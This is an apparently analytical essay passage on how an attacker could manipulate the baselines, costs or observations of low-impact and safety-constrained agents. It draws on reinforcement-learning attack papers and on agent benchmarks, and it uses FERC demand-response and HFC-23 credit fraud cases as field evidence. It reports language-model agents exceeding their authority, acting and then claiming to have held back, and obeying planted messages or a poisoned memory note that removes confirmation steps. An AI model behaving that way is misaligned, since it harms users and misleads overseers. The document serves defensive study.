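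*Deceptive Reinforcement Learning Under Adversarial Manipulations on Cost Signals* (Huang and Zhu, 2019) simulates a learner that controls a valve on a hydroelectric reservoir. The attacker falsifies the costs the learner receives so that the learner keeps the valve shut when the reservoir is full, which makes the water overflow. The true costs range from −10 to 30. Huang and Zhu calculated that the attack can't work unless the attacker changes at least one of these costs by 3.532 or more.

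The attacker can change the learner's behavior in one state by falsifying the cost in another. In another version of the experiment, he can falsify costs only when the reservoir is full, yet he can make the learner open the valve at both lower levels, whatever the true costs there. If the same held for an impact penalty, a false deviation at the dock gate could keep a robot away from everything that leads to the gate. But "cost" in this study is the quantity the learner minimizes, with no separate limit on harm, so the attack is a form of reward poisoning.

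Other learners do have a separate limit. They maximize reward while keeping their expected cost below a threshold κ. A common way to train them is to maximize

reward − λ · (cost − κ)

and to raise λ whenever the cost exceeds κ. This is close to an impact penalty in form, except that training sets the weight.

In *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) attacked trained agents of this kind by slightly altering their observations. In one task, a simulated car earns reward for driving fast and incurs a cost when it crosses a boundary or exceeds a speed limit. The table shows averages per episode.

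| Observations | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 561 | 0.16 |
| Altered to maximize cost | 625 | 184 |
| Altered to maximize reward | 625 | 184 |

The attacker could cause the violations just by making the car better at its task. The best permitted policy earns the most reward possible within the limit, so any policy that earns more must break the limit. An operator who watched only the reward would think the car had improved. The attack was easier to notice elsewhere. For a drone flying in circles, the reward-maximizing version of the attack cut the reward from 707 to 122.

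Training the car on random noise left its cost under attack at about 184. Training it against the attacks brought that cost close to zero but reduced its reward in normal conditions by about a tenth.

This attack happens at deployment, as the trader's do. A low-impact robot could break a vase that its altered camera feed doesn't show. But the cost here depends on fixed rules about speed and position, not a baseline, and the attacker uses the agent's policy and value estimates to choose the false observations. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) replaces those with models built from recorded demonstrations. It also warns against judging an attack by total cost alone, because an attack that ends an episode early can do more damage while lowering the total. An impact penalty summed over steps can also be lower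 when an episode ends early, even if the damage is greater.

Published attacks on cost-limited learners seem to target observations rather than recorded costs, but the effect of a false cost is easy to calculate. Suppose each delivery adds 0.2 to a robot's cost and the limit is 2 per shift, so it can make ten deliveries. If the trader raises the recorded cost to 0.5 per delivery, the robot can make only four. If he raises it above 2, the robot can make none, however valuable they are. With a fixed penalty weight λ instead of a limit, a valuable enough delivery could still outweigh the penalty. If the trader instead halves the recorded cost, the robot can make 20 deliveries and do twice the permitted damage.

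Defenses against corrupted feedback don't necessarily prevent this. *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (2026) points out that a line of earlier work limits how much reward a learner loses to corruption but doesn't address whether the learner still satisfies its constraints.

### An inflated record of past performance

Some learners have to stay close to the performance of an existing policy while they try out alternatives. *Conservative Bandits* (2016) introduced a constraint of this kind, which *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) writes as

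Σ r(aᵢ) ≥ (1 − α) · t · r(a_b)

The left side is the learner's total expected reward after t rounds. On the right, r(a_b) is what the baseline action earns per round, and α is the fraction of that reward the learner may give up. In *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020), the learner checks each proposed action against the constraint and takes the baseline action if the proposal fails.

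*Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) starts by assuming that the learner knows the baseline's reward, since a company usually has plenty of data on its current strategy. Anyone who can edit that data can change the standard the learner has to meet. Nobody seems to have published an experiment on this, but the effect can be worked out from the formula. Suppose the baseline really earns 10 per round, α is 0.1, and trying something new might earn nothing. The learner counts the rewards it actually receives.

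| Recorded baseline reward | Average the learner must keep up | Baseline rounds needed before the first trial |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.5 | 1 |
| 10 | 9 | 9 |
| 11 | 9.9 | 99 |
| 12 | 10.8 | it never tries anything |

Exaggerating the record by 10% makes the learner wait eleven times as long before trying anything new, and exaggerating it by 20% stops the learner from ever doing so. Understating the record lets the learner take risks that lose more than half of what the company normally earns.

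The attack's effect depends on how the learner calculates its running total. If it adds the recorded figure each time it takes the baseline action, both sides of the constraint rise together, and the learner again waits nine rounds.

This result is relevant to impact baselines because it shows that an outsider can hold an agent back by changing a reference figure, without altering any of the rewards the agent receives. However, the baseline here is a standard of performance rather than impact, and the stuck learner keeps doing whatever the company did before instead of sitting idle.

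### Language-model agents in staged scenes

Language-model agents that use tools can send emails, delete files and move money. In recent tests, researchers give them ordinary requests in environments where the obvious action would do something the user didn't want. These agents have no λ and don't calculate deviation, so whether they stop depends on the model's judgment and instructions. But the researchers, like the trader, arrange the environment in advance.

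*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 tasks involving emails, calendars and support tickets. In one, the user asks the agent to forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email, but the thread contains two messages from Alice with that subject. The instructions told every model to ask if a request was ambiguous. The models still acted without asking in 38.8% of the runs on ambiguous tasks. Across all tasks, 15.2% of runs included a change the user hadn't authorized. The rates varied with the surroundings:

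| What surrounds the item in the request | Runs with an unauthorized change | Ambiguous requests acted on without asking |
|---|---|---|
| Little or nothing | 9.4% | 10.6% |
| Recipients outside the organization | 11.0% | 16.7% |
| Related records in other tools | 21.0% | 62.2% |
| A thread, series or linked ticket | 22.1% | 76.1% |

These results are only associations, because the tasks also differed in other ways. They suggest that someone who can add a lookalike email or link a ticket could make an agent more likely to act wrongly. Agents acted more in tasks with the added clutter, whereas the trader's glasses make a low-impact robot stop.

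In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, for both wrongly acting and wrongly holding back. They used 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the agent should complete one task and hold back from the other, which differs by a single detail, such as a missing fact or a conflicting record. An agent that always refuses gets no pair right.

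When the agents should have held back, they refused or asked for clarification in 59.9% of runs and stopped without explanation in 17.8%. They went ahead in 19.7%, and in the remaining 2.6% they acted and then claimed to have held back. Several models canceled a flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. The best model got both tasks right in 59.5% of pairs.

The agents refused in 63.0% of runs on tasks that involved a change, hardly more than the 62.0% on tasks that were only requests for information. An impact penalty is meant to make an agent more cautious when its actions would change something. Given these results, a designer can't assume that a language model already has this caution.

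Most of these scenes contain no attacker, but the benchmark in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes malicious messages planted in the environment. Some tell the agent to do something the user never authorized, and others mislead it about what the user has allowed. Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of 6,864 runs with four models. The rate was 17.6% with malicious messages and 23.5% under ordinary pressures, such as those in the user's own instructions or settings. An attacker may therefore have more success arranging an innocent-looking scene than giving the agent orders.

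Agents that consulted the user before finishing exceeded their authority in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that didn't. This fits the suggestion that a low-impact agent should ask the user when its penalty is high. However, the agents chose when to ask, so asking may not have caused the difference.

A user can also persuade an agent to stop asking for confirmation. In an example from *The Memory Trap* (2026), a user has the agent delete an unimportant file and tells it not to bother confirming. The agent saves a note that the user prefers action to confirmation, even when the action is irreversible. The agent's next task is to remove a failing step that reapplies access rules to stored data. In ten runs without the note, the agent did nothing unsafe. Someone who could give the agent one harmless task might use it to plant such a note, which would have the same effect as getting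 an operator to lower λ.

*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) proposes that the designer label each tool by its effect, and that the agent get the user's confirmation before using any tool labeled as irreversible, such as one that sends an email or places an order. This rule has no baseline to manipulate, and the labels don't depend on the scene, so glasses on the floor don't change them. But a fixed label can be wrong in a rigged scene. Moving a file is normally reversible, so the agent wouldn't have to ask first. If the trader has set the destination folder to erase its contents every minute, the agent destroys the file without asking.

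## Baselines gamed for money in electricity and carbon-credit programs

Companies have manipulated baselines in programs that pay them to use less electricity or release less gas. None of these programs involved a low-impact agent, and the companies altered their own baselines, whereas the trader alters someone else's. But the programs ran for years with money at stake, so they are field evidence of what people do when changing a baseline is profitable.

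### Two paper mills in Maine

Some grid operators pay large customers to use less electricity than usual. Nobody can observe what a customer would otherwise have used, so the operator estimates it from earlier meter readings and pays for the difference:

payment = price × (baseline − actual use)

ISO New England, which runs the region's grid, started a program of this kind in 2005. The US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) later investigated several participants, including the Rumford Paper Company. According to FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013), a customer's baseline began as its average draw from the grid between 7 a.m. and 6 p.m. on its first five business days in the program. The operator then updated the baseline with each new day's readings, but skipped any day when it had accepted the customer's offer to use less. Without that exception, customers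 that cut their use would have lowered their own baselines. But if the operator accepted a customer's offers every day, the customer could keep its first baseline indefinitely.

Rumford's mill used about 95 megawatts (MW) and normally generated nearly all of it on site. In mid-2007, an energy consultant named Richard Silkman proposed a plan, which the mill carried out in four steps:

1. From July 24 to July 30, it turned down its generator during the hours that counted and bought power from the grid instead. Its draw jumped to between 30 and 45 MW just before 7 a.m. and fell to between 5 and 10 MW just after 6 p.m.
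2. The operator used these readings to set the mill's baseline.
3. The mill turned the generator back up and ran as it always had, so its ordinary draw now looked like a large reduction.
4. It offered this reduction nearly every weekday at the lowest price allowed, $50 per megawatt-hour. Market prices were almost always higher, so the operator accepted the offers and the baseline hardly changed.

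Rumford expected to spend an extra $120,000 on power in the first step and to recover it within a week. By early February 2008, it had received $2.84 million without reducing its consumption.

Another Maine mill, Lincoln Paper and Tissue, did the same thing on a smaller scale. According to FERC's *Order Assessing Civil Penalty* (2013), it turned down an old generator by 3 MW, which raised its draw from the grid from about 16 to 19 MW and cost it about $10,000 over the five days. The operator paid just over $5,000 for the first day's supposed reduction, and Lincoln's share came to $379,016 in total. On seven days, the operator didn't accept Lincoln's offer, usually because the mill had missed the deadline. This allowed the baseline to adjust, and by February it had fallen from 19.39 to 17.73 MW. Those seven days removed about half of the inflation, which suggests that the update rule would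 have worked if Lincoln hadn't been able to suspend it.

Lincoln argued that its generator had been reducing the mill's demand on the grid all along, so turning it down showed how much grid power the mill would have used without it. FERC replied that the baseline was supposed to reflect the mill's routine, and that Lincoln only had to run the mill as usual. The designer of a low-impact agent must also decide what counts as doing nothing when defining the no-op. Lincoln was reducing demand every day if doing nothing means leaving the generator off, but never reduced it if doing nothing means carrying on as normal.

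The meters in both mills were accurate, but the week they recorded was unusual. A starting-state baseline has the same weakness because it is also an observation. For example, the trader's crates really were in front of his rival's door when the robot started. An inaction baseline is a prediction, so manipulation of it may be harder to prove. FERC could compare Lincoln's five days with the mill's usual operations, but nobody can observe what would have happened if the agent had done nothing.

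### A week of waste for 38 days of payments

A baseline calculated from a limited recent period can't stay frozen forever, but a company can keep raising it. FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2024) describes how Linde, which distills gases from air, did this at an Indiana plant that needs up to 330 MW. MISO, the grid operator, calculated the baseline from certain days within the previous 45. It, too, normally left out days when it had accepted an offer.

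Linde worked out that seven days of high consumption would set its baseline for the next 38. It planned production in cycles, first using more power without making offers, then using less and collecting payments. Between December 2019 and February 2022, the high periods averaged 6.5 days and the paid periods 41. Starting in 2020, Linde also ran some equipment solely to use more electricity and vented the resulting gases into the air.

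Someone could exploit a restarted impact baseline in a similar way by arranging the environment just before each restart. A shorter look-back period would make Linde's method less profitable. If the period were 21 days, the plant would need seven days of high consumption for every 14 days of payments. But a baseline based on fewer ordinary days would be less accurate for a plant that wasn't gaming it and whose consumption varied from week to week.

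| Company | Received | Civil penalty | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rumford | $2.84 million | $10 million | Bankrupt, settled the repayment and the penalty for $3.04 million |
| Lincoln | $0.38 million | $5 million | Bankrupt, both sums became claims on its assets |
| Linde | $48.5 million | $10.5 million | Agreed to repay the full amount and pay the penalty |

Rumford settled for only $200,000 more than it had received. FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2016) states that the amount the Lincoln mill would pay was not yet known. All three companies agreed to FERC's account of the facts in their settlements but did not admit a violation.

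Silkman is the closest person in these cases to an outside manipulator, since his firm received 5% of the payments that came from another company's baseline. FERC imposed penalties of $1.25 million on him and $7.5 million on his firm, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Issues Three Civil Penalties Regarding Manipulation of ISO-NE's Demand Response Program* (2013). But he worked with the mill's consent, while the trader works without the consent of the robot's owner. The mill's managers repeatedly asked whether the plan was legitimate, and he and his firm told them it was.

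### Producing more gas in order to destroy it

Factories that make the refrigerant HCFC-22 also produce a waste gas, HFC-23. Under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, some of these factories could earn credits for destroying it. Each credit represents one tonne of carbon dioxide kept out of the air, and a buyer can use it to emit a tonne more. Because the treaty's rules treated HFC-23 as 11,700 times as potent as carbon dioxide, destroying a tonne could earn 11,700 credits. If the baseline assumes that the factory would have released all of its waste gas, then

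credits = 11,700 × HCFC-22 output × waste rate

where the waste rate is the amount of HFC-23 per tonne of HCFC-22. An invented factory that makes 10,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 a year at a waste rate of 2% would earn 2.34 million credits. By letting the rate rise to 4%, it would earn another 2.34 million, worth €23.4 million at €10 each. Destroying the extra gas would cost less than a tenth of that, since Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests* (2016) puts the cost below €1 per credit. The extra gas never reaches the air. The harm comes from the buyers, who can emit another 2.34 million tonnes although nobody has made a corresponding reduction.

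Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin (2015), in *Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?*, examined two Russian sites that each produced HCFC-22 and sulphur hexafluoride (SF₆), a gas used in electrical equipment. Two of the three credit projects there began with safeguards against inflated baselines. In June 2011, a change in how these projects calculated reductions removed the safeguards, retroactively from January 2010. From the second quarter of 2011, the two projects produced far more of both waste gases than ever before. The third project, which covered SF₆ at one site, never had safeguards, and its waste also rose once it could earn credits.

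The best evidence that the operators did this deliberately is the timing. Waste generation rose in all four plants, two for each gas, exactly when producing more waste became profitable, and it stayed high. Most of the increase came from higher waste rates, not higher output, so growing demand for the products can't explain it. *Russian industry paid to increase emissions under UN carbon credits scheme* (Yeo, 2015) reported that the rate for SF₆ at one plant rose from a historical 2% to 16.9%. Kollmuss and colleagues estimated that 28 to 33 million credits were excess, or 66% to 79% of the credits issued for periods without safeguards.

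According to the original documents for two projects, the sites had already been destroying some HFC-23 before the projects began. In 2011, the operators declared this inaccurate and said they had destroyed none, although Russia's national emissions inventory still reported some earlier recovery. One auditing firm had confirmed the original account, and a different firm confirmed the revision. Removing earlier destruction from the record can raise a project's baseline even if nothing at the factory changes.

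Yeo explains that the host country approved projects under this scheme, and that Russia's emissions had fallen so far after the Soviet collapse that it could easily meet its Kyoto target. The Russian government therefore had little reason to object. This failure is less likely with a low-impact agent because its designer would usually want an accurate baseline, but an operator who cares only about finished deliveries might have as little reason to check the baseline as Russia did.

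Factories in developing countries earned credits through a separate scheme, the Clean Development Mechanism, which had more international oversight. Even with that oversight, *Perverse incentives under the CDM* (Schneider, 2011) found that plants produced significantly less HFC-23 in periods when they couldn't claim credits for destroying it. The scheme's rules also seemed to be the main influence on how much HCFC-22 the plants made. Plants may therefore treat a limit on how much production can earn credits as a target.

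### What the repairs cost in accuracy

The table applies five possible rules to three invented factories. Credits don't change the waste rates at two of them, which are 1.5% and 3.5%. The third factory cheats by raising its rate from the normal 2% to 4% when it starts earning credits. Accurate baselines would be 1.5%, 3.5% and 2%.

| Waste rate used in the baseline | Honest, 1.5% | Honest, 3.5% | Cheating, 2% raised to 4% |
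|---|---|---|---|
| Current rate | 1.5% | 3.5% | 4% |
| Current rate, capped at 3% | 1.5% | 3% | 3% |
| Rate recorded before the project | 1.5% | 3.5% | 2% |
| Recorded rate, reduced by a fifth | 1.2% | 2.8% | 1.6% |
| Benchmark of 1.5% for everyone | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% |

A cap limits the gain from cheating, but it still pays the cheating factory to raise its rate to 3%, and it denies credits to the honest factory above that level. The fixed historical rate gives the right answer for all three if nobody inflated the record. According to Carbon Pulse, some plants had increased HCFC-22 production from 2001 to 2004, the years used to set their baselines. A historical rate also becomes outdated. A factory that later reduced its waste to save money would keep earning credits for the difference.

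Reducing every recorded rate by a fifth takes credits from both honest and cheating factories. If the cheating factory had raised its rate from 2% to 4% before the records began, its reduced rate would be 3.2%, still well above the true 2%.

Only the benchmark removes the reward for a higher waste rate, because a factory cannot change the rate in its baseline. Schneider proposed an ambitious benchmark for this reason. Under it, however, the honest factory at 3.5% would receive less than half the credits it deserves, and any factory could still earn more by raising its output. Waste rates at real plants vary this much. Munnings, Leard and Bento (2016), in *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects*, report rates of 1.5% and 3% at American plants that had improved their processes, and rates above 4% elsewhere.

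Munnings and colleagues also tested whether cautious rules had made up for the inflated credits. They studied 12 projects in China and Mexico between 2006 and 2013 and estimated what each would have emitted without the scheme. They concluded that the reductions that earned no credits had probably almost equaled the credits issued without real reductions, so the projects had little net effect on emissions. This conclusion depends on assumptions about what the projects would have emitted, and the Russian projects used substantially different rules.

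Even if the estimate is right, a low-impact agent wouldn't benefit from this kind of averaging. A tonne over-credited at one factory can offset a tonne under-credited at another, because both affect the same atmosphere. But if a robot's baseline exaggerates the impact of a useful delivery and hides the impact of a harmful one, the robot will skip the useful delivery and make the harmful one, even if the average penalty is accurate.

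Cautious baselines can also discourage useful projects. If credits sell for €10 per tonne and the baseline allows credits for only half of a project's real reductions, the project earns €5 for each tonne it cuts. Destroying HFC-23 is still very profitable at that rate, but a project that costs €6 per tonne won't go ahead. Carbon Pulse reports that Munnings and colleagues acknowledged this limit on their findings, since HFC-23 is unusually cheap to destroy. The European Union and New Zealand went further and banned HFC-23 credits from their carbon markets, which also excluded credits for genuine reductions.

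New England's grid operator raised the minimum offer rather than revise the baseline formula, because it expected a revision to take from several months to more than a year. By February 11, 2008, the minimum was $121 per megawatt-hour. With a higher minimum, the operator would accept offers less often, so baselines would adjust more regularly. Rumford stopped making offers when the rule changed, and the operator accepted none from Lincoln after February 7. But the higher minimum also shut out honest customers who would have reduced their use for, say, $80 per megawatt-hour on days when that was the market price.

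### Judging why the baseline changed

FERC could also investigate why a company had behaved as it did, which can't be done with a penalty formula. Lincoln objected that no rule had prohibited it from turning down its generator during the five days. FERC answered that it didn't have to describe every kind of fraud in advance. It pointed out that Lincoln had turned the generator down only during the hours that counted, even though this cost it money, and had checked that successful daily offers would freeze its baseline.

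The same reasoning might help a robot recognize that the trader's wire between the dock gate and the shelf of vases is there to influence it, since the wire has no other use. But FERC had years to gather evidence between opening its investigation in 2008 and ruling against Lincoln in 2013. The robot would have to reach its conclusion before leaving the dock, because a broken vase can't be restored the way money can be repaid.
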